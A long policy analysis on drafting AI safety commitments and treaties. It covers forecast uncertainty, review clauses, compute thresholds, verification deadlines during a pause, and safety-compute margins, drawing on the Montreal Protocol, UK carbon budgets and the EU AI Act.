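Some people are more alarmed than the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timing an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

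Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. The length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability in OpenAI's real internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend or "AI 2027" implied.

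Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and most research isn't well specified. A drafter should therefore ask whether the feared harm involves well-specified tasks. Breaking into a computer network has a clear test of success, so benchmark trends are a fair guide to it. For fully automated research, Naam's slower figures deserve more weight.

### How earlier forecasts scored

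Forecasts for a year or less have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overshot for 2025, though it saw little reason for them as a whole to revise much. For 2026, forecasts have been too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, below the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues draw from METR's report.

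"AI 2027" shows how much a forecast's score depends on which measures are counted. In an early grading, its authors estimated that progress was moving at 65 percent of the predicted pace, but the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. By August the authors' overall estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In November they concluded from METR's figures that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

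Over longer periods, well-known forecasts have mostly been too slow. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years was largely accurate, but it placed the start of American chip export controls in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in late 2022. A much-cited 2023 model by Tom Davidson moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats even 2043 as rather late. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. Since AGI hasn't arrived, these AGI dates look wrong only by comparison with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

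### Four uncertainties, four remedies

Uncertainty about "timelines" covers several unknowns, and a drafter who treats them as one may choose the wrong remedy. One is when a capability will arrive. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. No fixed calendar suits a range that wide, so the terms should depend on measured capability wherever possible.

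The forecast could also be wrong about how fast progress runs after an Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts AGI 18 months later, but in simulations by its forecaster Brendan Halstead, the gap ranges from under six months to over ten years. A trigger for adjusting the commitments would handle this better than a yearly review, which could come too late.

A given amount of compute may also produce more or less capability than expected. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without any faster growth in training compute, and a limit on that growth would not have caught the change. Shortages of good training data could instead reduce the capability gained from additional compute. Anyone who sets a FLOP threshold should have experts re-estimate at each review what a model trained with that much compute can do.

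The least understood quantity is how much safety research reduces risk. The AI Futures Project offers its drop in takeover risk from 75 to 40 percent only as an example, and says it is highly uncertain about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. A drafter can't estimate the error here as one can for dates, because there is no series of past forecasts to score. A larger safety share helps only if the research works, so the commitment needs another response, such as withholding a model, in case it doesn't.

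### Data centres take longer than forecasts last

Acquiring chips and constructing buildings adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimated how long a lab waits for more compute at different levels of investment.

| What the lab has to do | Rough investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
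| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site should take four to five years. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year on average.

A lab that ordered a two-year project in April 2025 would open it in April 2027. During those two years, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, nearly all the compute available for safety research before then will be compute labs already own, rent or have on order, so a promise to build new capacity for safety mainly helps if progress is slower.

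### Building the range

Suppose a drafter is preparing a three-year commitment to start in January 2027.

1. Choose the milestone that matters most to the commitment, and keep to one definition. Here it is the Superhuman AI Researcher.
2. Write down a fast, a median and a slow date. The methods in the November update give central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028, with late 2027 near the middle.
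3. Find the group's largest revision in each direction over a period no longer than the gap between reviews. With so few revisions, an average would mean little. Lifland once moved about three years earlier in under three months, and once about three and a half years later in nine months.
4. Move the fast date earlier and the slow date later by those amounts. The fast date can't go back past the signing, because METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

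| Path | Date before widening | Date after widening | What happens under the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | February 2027 | January 2027 | The milestone arrives before anyone has held a review |
| Median | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | It arrives before most data centres ordered at the signing can open |
| Slow | Mid-2028 | About the end of 2031 | It doesn't arrive during the commitment at all |

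The original dates span about sixteen months and the widened ones about five years. The wider span seems reasonable because the forecasters' own ranges from August were also wide. The end of 2031 is less than two years after Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder and decades before Lifland's.

5. Pair each date with both a fast and a slow run of progress afterwards, since an early start doesn't guarantee a quick finish. Six months and five years would be reasonable values for the time from an Automated Coder to AGI.
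6. Repeat the exercise at every review, without assuming that the range will have narrowed. One of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, but thinks it could easily grow, particularly if progress turns out slower than expected.

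## Setting the term and writing the review clause

No single expiry date suits a drafter whose dates run from January 2027 to the end of 2031. A better approach is a long-term commitment whose numbers expire sooner, with a review clause connecting the two. The drafter has to decide how long each number lasts, what triggers a review, what evidence counts, which terms can change, how the parties vote, and what applies if they can't agree.

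### How long each number should last

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 creates an open-ended duty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but has ministers set the limits in five-year carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions for its period. Ministers must set each budget by the end of June in the twelfth year before it starts, so they had until June 2021 to set the one for 2033 to 2037. This gives investors time to plan power stations and grids. Britain met its first three budgets, though the recession after 2008 and the pandemic made that easier.

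The notice period should be about as long as the slowest investment that depends on the committed number. Twelve years is too long for AI, because even a very large data centre takes only two to three years to build, and AI forecasts can shift by years in less time than that. For a training limit, a few months' notice is enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts a typical large training run at two to six months. It also suggests that regulators publish a likely range for future thresholds so that developers can plan around it. A minimum for safety compute needs longer notice, perhaps a year, because developers have to hire people and order chips.

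*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models governments that sign a treaty without knowing who will gain most from it. They find out as the treaty operates, and can renegotiate at a cost. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from a limited term with a planned renegotiation. If renegotiating is expensive, they should do it less often. If results vary a lot from year to year, they should wait longer before renegotiating, because it takes more years to tell whether poor results are due to the treaty or to chance.

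Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last forever, but Italy and West Germany worried about its effect on their civilian nuclear industries. The parties settled on 25 years, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos examined a random sample of treaties and found that governments more often limit a treaty's duration when they face more uncertainty. This finding shows what governments choose, which is weaker evidence for limited terms than a finding that they work better.

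Uncertainty about AI is very high, which favours early renegotiation. But measurements such as METR's are also noisy, so a panel that reset the numbers every month would mostly react to noise.

 A reasonable compromise is a yearly number, reviewed by a small body that can meet cheaply and at short notice.

### Fixed dates or events

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold but no date for reviewing it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission must amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

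By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and the Commission planned to brief governments that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

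Fixed dates in the same law didn't hold either. Companies were due to start meeting the rules for high-risk AI systems on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved this to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so legislators changed the dates, even though this required a new law. The Commission left alone the number it could change by itself, so making a term easy to amend evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will amend it.

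California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The term currently means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Any change the department recommends takes effect only if the legislature passes it.

Erben and colleagues compare scheduled reviews with continuous assessment by an expert body. Developers can time their releases and disclosures around a known review date, and six months may be too long to wait after a breakthrough. Continuous assessment avoids the wait but leaves developers less sure which rules will apply. The researchers recommend reviews twice a year, with the option of calling one early, though they lean towards continuous assessment in their detailed analysis.

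A drafter can combine them by setting a latest date for each review and letting an event bring it forward. The power to call an early review should belong to someone who doesn't profit from delay. In a company's promise, for example, the outside panel should have it as well as the company. (Terms that change automatically, without a review, are a separate tool.)

### What evidence the review must consider

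The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to assess their controls at least every four years. Before each assessment, expert panels report on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs. The parties therefore argue about how to respond to a shared set of findings, and a government that dislikes the findings can't substitute its own.

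In Britain, ministers may alter a carbon budget only if the circumstances on which they based it have changed significantly, and they must first get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. In 2011 the government adopted a budget for 2023 to 2027 and promised to review it in 2014, partly because some ministers feared that Britain was moving faster than the rest of the EU. The committee found no change that justified loosening the budget, and the government kept it.

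An AI commitment can use the same test if its makers write down the forecast they relied on. Suppose a lab promises 15 percent of its compute to safety research and records that it expects an Automated Coder in 2028, compute that doubles every six months, and strong competition. The panel has a reason to revise the percentage if compute growth stalls, but not if a rival catches up, because the lab already expected strong competition when it made the promise.

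Erben and colleagues propose that each review of the EU's threshold examine how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficiently developers now train them. Gains in training efficiency are hard to measure because most researchers can't afford experiments at the scale of the largest models. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would help, because its technical body could test models trained below the cap to find out what a given amount of compute can now produce.

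### Which terms the review may change

Governments can change the Montreal Protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the amount or timing of cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, whereas the United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants.

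Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their technical body could change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Changes to the treaty's purposes or to who governs it would need a formal amendment. This keeps a technical review from reopening the whole agreement.

The reviewers also need to know what the number is for. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But if the purpose is to watch the leading models, the threshold should rise as those models grow, or the regulator will spend its time on old ones. Erben and colleagues prefer this purpose and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination.

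A single increase wouldn't last long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects total AI compute, estimates how much of it will go to training, and divides that compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Projected total by the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
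| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

By the end of 2028, the higher threshold would therefore cover more than twice as many models as the lower one did in April 2025. The projection counts models worldwide, including some that the EU wouldn't regulate, and it leaves out companies that modify other developers' models.

A formula would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers couldn't be sure in advance where the threshold would be, and a leading lab could move it by choosing when to disclose a large run, as Erben and colleagues warn. The formula would also miss a small model that had become dangerous through better algorithms. It suits a filter much better than a ban, because a ban whose threshold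 rose with the largest run would permit ever larger runs.

### The voting rule

The parties to the Montreal Protocol must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment also binds the countries that voted against it. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, perhaps because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

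In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The treaty's voting rule doesn't fully explain these changes, since chemical companies were also developing substitutes and the evidence of damage was getting stronger. AI developers have no comparable substitute for training compute.

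The EU has a stricter voting rule for changing the spending ceilings in its seven-year budget. All member states must agree, and the European Parliament must consent. In June 2023 the Commission proposed a mid-term revision of the 2021–27 budget, mainly to support Ukraine and cover higher interest costs. Hungary blocked it that December, and the governments reached agreement only in February 2024. The revision provided €50 billion in grants and loans for Ukraine and added about €21 billion of new money to the budget. The unanimity rule allowed a large change, but agreement took eight months during a war, and one government could hold up the rest.

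A qualified majority differs from unanimity only when there are more than two parties. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft would start with two members, so any majority would have to be unanimous. A company's promise has the opposite problem, because if its own board decides, the company needs no one else's agreement. An outside panel with an odd number of members avoids both problems.

### What happens if nobody agrees

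Suppose two countries cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and agree to review the cap after two years. At the review, country A wants to keep it and country B wants to raise it to 10²⁶.

If the cap lapses without an agreement, B can refuse to sign anything but 10²⁶, and A will probably accept because its alternative is no cap. B also has a reason to drag out the talks, and its companies can start preparing larger runs before they end. If the cap continues without an agreement, A can refuse an increase until B offers something in return, such as more inspections. The countries, the evidence and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so the default outcome alone changes the likely result by a factor of ten.

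| Commitment | Who can change the number | If they don't agree or don't act |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The parties, by a qualified majority if necessary | The existing schedule of cuts continues |
| UK carbon budgets | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | The budget stays in force |
| EU seven-year budget | All member states, with the European Parliament's consent | The old ceilings stay, and the last year's ceilings carry over if there is no new budget |
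| EU AI Act threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's definitions | The legislature | The definitions stay as they are |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The council, by consensus | The old cap stays, and an emergency change ends after thirty days |

All six continue by default, but an unchanged compute cap gets looser in practice as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a training run at the cap three years after signing would achieve what would have taken sixteen times as much compute at signing. To allow only the original level of capability, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 6 × 10²². The draft treaty's thirty-day limit on emergency changes also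 applies to reductions, which makes the loosening harder to correct.

For a cap meant to prevent irreversible harm, the default could be a reduction that matches the algorithmic progress measured since the last review. The parties would have to agree by vote to set a higher cap. But one stubborn country could then keep a cap that everyone else considers pointless. Making the technical body's recommendation the default, within limits the parties set at signing, would reduce that risk.

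A lapse is more defensible where the harm is mostly financial, as with an option to buy more chips. The prospect of a lapse can also force reluctant parties to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created some of that pressure with little risk of a lapse. Its parties had to hold a conference after 25 years, but the conference could choose only between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods.

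### How compute growth sets a deadline

A default that keeps the old terms in force is no use if a party would rather cheat than comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this can happen during a pause even if neither country's AI improves. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research for 36 months but keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months.

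1. **The follower restarts in secret.** If it does so at the beginning of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.
2. **Waiting makes cheating faster.** A follower that restarts later has more chips. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.
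3. **Inspections have to make cheating unattractive.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side finds out in time. Suppose inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they miss it for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if this chance is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
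4. **Both countries have to be willing to pay for the inspections.** They cost each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. So *m* can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056.
5. **The two conditions set a minimum response time.** Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth.

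Changing the inputs moves this date a lot.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
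| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less to gain from cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. With half-price inspections, the model stops applying at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so that month does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

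### The latest safe review date

Gan's condition can be turned into a rule for drafters. Let *T*(*d*) be the follower's catch-up time if it cheats in month *d*, and *r* the time the leader needs to restart. *C*, *B* and *R* are the payoffs from cooperating, cheating undetected and racing, and *k* is the cost of one unit of inspection. The existing terms hold as long as

*T*(*d*) ≥ *r* + [*k* / (*C* − *R*)] × ln[(*B* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)].

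The latest month in which the review can safely begin is the last month that satisfies this condition, minus the time it takes to hold the review and bring its decision into force.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties must receive a proposed adjustment six months before they meet, and it takes effect six months after they receive notice of the decision. On that timetable, the review of a pause would have to begin by about month 7 for new terms to take effect by month 18.9. If the leader also needed two months to restart, the review would have to begin before the pause did. The review conference in Scher and colleagues' draft comes after three years, which is far too late in Gan's main example. However, the draft's technical body could act sooner, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

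A treaty should not specify month 18.9, because Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration, and no data support them. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that both sides believe the findings, and that the leader always has 12 months to cheat before the follower loses its position. If the leader's window shrinks as its own compute grows, the date can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

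Another assumption is that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final capability level first. Someone who thinks only the finish matters would therefore worry less about this kind of breach. The leader must also be willing to restart. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. With these risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

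"Holds" is also a weak standard, because it means only that a country does not gain on average by cheating. A country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of escaping detection. Inspections that catch a breach nine times in ten at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The rule is more useful for comparing clauses than for choosing a date. In the example, each month cut from the restart time extends the agreement by about four months, so a rehearsed plan for responding to a breach may help more than negotiating longer over the term. The deadline exists only because compute keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the follower's catch-up time. If the treaty also stopped growth in the compute available for a secret programme, that time would stop falling.

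## Sizing the margins

A margin absorbs the small forecasting errors that arise between reviews even when the forecast is good. The parties will keep reopening the commitment or quietly break it if the margin is too small, but too large a margin means the promised number no longer restricts anyone.

### Four forms of margin

A band lets the actual figure differ from the target by a stated amount. A 15 percent safety floor with a three-point band allows spending as low as 12 percent, so the lab has effectively promised only 12 percent unless it must also average 15 percent over the year.

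A reserve is capacity that stays unassigned until a need appears. A lab might keep 3 percent of its chips in reserve and run interruptible customer jobs on them. A compute contract with an option to expand does much the same.

Carrying forward moves an unused allowance, or spending above a minimum, into the next period. Borrowing lets the lab exceed its ceiling or miss its floor now if it accepts a tighter limit later. The illustrative 15 percent promise combined a band with short-term borrowing, since it let the lab fall three points short if it made up the difference in the next quarter.

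| Form | On a compute ceiling | On a safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| Band | Suits small overruns, though developers will plan up to the top of it | Suits quarterly variation, if the yearly average must still meet the floor |
| Reserve | Suits it best: the developer plans below the ceiling and keeps the gap for overruns | Suits it best: safety teams can claim extra chips at short notice |
| Carrying forward | Defeats a cap on single runs, and loosens a cap on yearly totals | Works if the lab counts computing work and not percentage points |
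| Borrowing | Tolerable in small amounts on a yearly total | Dangerous |

Carrying unused allowances forward defeats a cap on single training runs, because a developer could save ten allowances of 10²⁵ FLOP and use them for one run of 10²⁶. The problem is milder for a cap on yearly totals. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, an operation saved for a year achieves about two and a half times as much, so saved allowances would have to shrink by about 60 percent a year to offset this.

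Borrowing is dangerous for a safety floor because, as a lab grows, repayment takes a smaller share of its compute. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips withholds 5,000 of them from its safety teams for a quarter and promises to repay the same amount of computing a year later. If its stock doubles every six months, it will then have 400,000 chips and repayment will take 1.25 percent of them instead of 5 percent, so the lab gains by postponing safety work whenever it can.

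Counting the debt in percentage points would make the lab return 20,000 chips, which is fairer, but the chips can't make up for the lost time. Safety work often matters more when done early, because later work builds on it and a dangerous capability may arrive before the lab repays the chips. Any loan from a safety floor should therefore be small and due within a quarter or so. Labs may also borrow without admitting it. If the safety teams can't use all their chips this quarter and the lab takes them back until next year, that is a loan, even if the lab calls it carrying unspent compute forward.

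### A floor with freedom above it

If outsiders could verify what a lab needed, they could write each need into the commitment beforehand. Margin is for needs that only the lab can see, but the lab may exaggerate them.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this problem for someone planning how much to save. Before spending, the person learns how urgent current spending is, which nobody else can observe, but by then they also undervalue saving. Under certain conditions, the person does best by committing in advance to a minimum level of saving while staying completely free to save more.

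The same mathematics applies to a government that likes spending more than its citizens do, though the best rule then becomes a cap. It also applies to people who ignore how their choices benefit others. That case is closest to AI safety, since a lab pays for safety research while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

This example uses invented numbers. Let *s* be the share of compute that goes to safety, and *θ* the urgency of the lab's other uses of compute. Beforehand, everyone agrees that a split is worth *θ* ln(1 − *s*) + 0.25 ln *s*. The urgency is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and only the lab learns the actual value. When the lab chooses the split, it gives safety only 80 percent of the agreed weight, or 0.20 instead of 0.25.

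| Urgency of other uses | Best safety share | Lab's choice with no rule | Lab's choice with the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.25 | 16.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 16.7% |

With no rule, the lab always gives safety too little. A fixed share of 20 percent would correct this on average but make no use of what the lab knows. The best rule is a floor of 16.7 percent. Without the floor, the lab would choose a lower share whenever urgency is above 1. The average urgency in those cases is 1.25, and 16.7 percent is the right share at that level.

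A floor of 14.3 percent, the right share in the most urgent case, would be too low. The lab would sometimes choose between 14.3 and 16.7 percent when at least 17.2 percent would be better. The lower floor gives a better result only when urgency is above about 1.37, and those gains are smaller than the losses in the other cases. Stronger temptation raises the best floor. If the lab gave safety only half its agreed weight, the best floor would be 20 percent and the lab would never choose more, so no useful freedom would remain.

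A simple floor is the best rule only if needs don't become rare too quickly as their urgency rises. If *f* is the probability density of urgency *θ*, and *β* is the weight the lab gives safety (0.8 here), then *θf′*(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*) must be at least −(2 − *β*)/(1 − *β*) in the range where the lab is free to choose. In the example, that bound is −6, and the constant density makes the left side 0, so the condition holds. Amador and colleagues show that where the condition fails, a better rule exists, such as one that also bans some choices above the minimum.

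A more serious complication is that the result assumes urgency has an upper limit. If it has no limit and extreme needs are likely enough, the best rule may be no floor at all. An escape clause can cover some extreme cases, such as a fire or a cyberattack, because outsiders can verify that they happened.

In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two other results in the original paper and showed that the best rule sometimes includes deliberate waste. A lab, for example, might be allowed to go below the floor only if it also left some chips idle. A lab under real pressure might accept that condition, while one that was exaggerating the pressure would have less reason to.

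The analogy to AI is weak in several places. Nobody has measured how much labs undervalue safety, or how their private needs vary, so a drafter can copy the form of the rule but not the 16.7 percent figure. The many-period version of the model assumes each period's pressure is independent of the last, but a rival's lead can persist for years. Halac and Yared extend the model to governments whose shocks persist. Spending above the floor is on the safe side only if it makes AI safer. Some safety research also advances capabilities, and a lab with full discretion could label almost any spending as safety.

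### A formula for the size

Suppose a lab is deciding how many chips to hold for its safety teams next year. Its median estimate is 10,000, so the need is equally likely to be higher or lower. Each missing chip delays research, and each surplus chip costs money while it sits idle. The lab should keep adding chips until the expected benefit of one more equals its expected cost. At that point,

chance that the chips are enough = cost of a shortfall / (cost of a shortfall + cost of an excess),

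with both costs measured per chip. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

If a missing chip costs nine times as much as an idle one, the ratio is 0.9, and the lab should hold enough chips to meet its need in 90 percent of cases. If the need is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and *σ* is the standard deviation of that logarithm, the margin above the median is e^(1.28*σ*) − 1, because the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle.

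- With *σ* = 0.2, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.22 of the median. The margin is 29 percent, and the lab holds 12,900 chips.
- With *σ* = 0.5, the factor is 1.65. The margin is 90 percent, and the lab holds 19,000 chips.

Nine thousand spare chips are expensive, but they don't weaken any promise. A margin on a ceiling or floor does, because it permits what the commitment would otherwise forbid. With *σ* = 0.5, for example, a training cap intended to be 10²⁵ FLOP rises to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

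The margin for a floor goes below the target, so the lab divides by the same factor. With *σ* = 0.2, a 15 percent safety floor becomes 11.6 percent, a margin of 3.4 points, which is close to the three points in the illustrative promise. The floor becomes 7.9 percent with *σ* = 0.5 and 4.2 percent with *σ* = 1. The last figure is lower than the 5 percent that labs already spend in Gan's scenario, so a lab could keep that promise without changing its spending.

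The ratio of 0.9 also reflects the lab's point of view, in which being held to too high a floor is nine times as bad as having freedom it doesn't need. Someone who fears that safety research will be neglected might reverse that weighting. The ratio would then be 0.1, and with *σ* = 0.5 the floor should be 28.5 percent. The formula doesn't determine whose weighting should count, but using it requires each side to state one, which is more useful than haggling over the margin itself.

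Resetting the number more often reduces the uncertainty that the margin has to cover. Suppose a drafter fixes an absolute amount of compute and expects total compute to double every six to twelve months, with a 10 percent chance each of faster and slower growth. At a ratio of 0.9, this uncertainty alone requires the following margin.

| Time until the number is reset | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 9% |
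| 6 months | 19% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 3 years | 183% |

A commitment set as a share of current compute doesn't need this margin, because the commitment grows with total compute. It still needs a margin for uncertainty about how much safety work is useful, and that margin could easily be larger.

A margin wide enough to cover the errors in a three-year AI forecast would therefore leave little of the commitment. It is better to size the margin for ordinary variation over a quarter or a year, and to handle forecast errors through reviews and triggers. Governments budget in a similar way, typically holding 2 to 3 percent of spending for routine deviations and changing the budget for larger ones, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU budget flexibility* (2025).

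### The EU's reserves

The formula also assumes that the size of the margin doesn't affect needs, which the EU's experience suggests is not entirely true. The EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 began with about €26 billion of flexibility in 2018 prices, or 2.4 percent of planned spending. Some of this was unallocated money below the spending ceilings, and the rest was in "special instruments", which can fund spending above them.

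In the first three years, the EU used 42 percent of the initial amount, almost exactly the share of the budget period that had passed. But the funds differed widely, as these figures for 2021 to 2024 in current prices show.

| Source of flexibility | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster and emergency reserve | €5.6 billion | 97% |
| Flexibility Instrument, for unforeseen spending | €4.5 billion | 90% |
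| Unallocated margins | €4.1 billion | 44% |
| Fund for workers displaced by globalisation | €0.6 billion | 8% |

The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had proposed these amounts without a detailed analysis of future needs. The Commission based the size of the disaster fund on past use, without allowing for the projected rise in severe weather, and asked for more money for displaced workers although demand was falling. The auditors recommended merging the special instruments into one. Pooling helps because needs rarely peak together. If four safety teams have independent needs of similar size, one shared reserve can be about half as large as four separate ones combined and protect the teams about equally well.

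About half of the money went to humanitarian emergencies and natural disasters, the purpose of such funds. Another 12 percent covered inflation. But 6 percent went to existing programmes, pilot projects and similar spending that was not a response to an unforeseen event. The pilot projects alone cost €72–107 million every year. In years when the margins ran out in some areas, the EU paid for these projects from the Flexibility Instrument, even though that money is for unforeseen expenses, a term the law never defined.

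This routine use was small, and it came from a margin of only 2.4 percent, with both the Parliament and the Council approving the spending. A lab that approves its own withdrawals from a 29 percent margin would have far more opportunity for routine use. An AI commitment should at least list what counts as an unforeseen need and require the lab to publish each use of the margin.

Some of the EU's other rules are worth copying. A quarter of each year's disaster money must remain available until the last quarter. Before using most of the flexible funds, the Commission must also look for money it can move from elsewhere. In 14 of the 20 cases the auditors examined where this duty applied, the Commission found alternatives covering 6 to 68 percent of the need. A margin that expires, however, may encourage people to find a use for it, since the Commission told the auditors that it would use money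 about to lapse before money it could keep.

### Banking and borrowing in Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act lets ministers borrow at most 1 percent of the next five-year carbon budget but lets them carry forward an entire surplus, according to the official notes on *Section 17*. Before doing either, they must obtain and consider the Climate Change Committee's advice. For the budget that began in 2023, 1 percent is about 20 million tonnes, or roughly two and a half weeks of emissions.

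The UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* (2025) reports that emissions came in under all three completed budgets and are on track to do so again. Ministers have therefore had no reason to borrow, so this record can't show whether the borrowing limit would hold if they wanted to exceed it.

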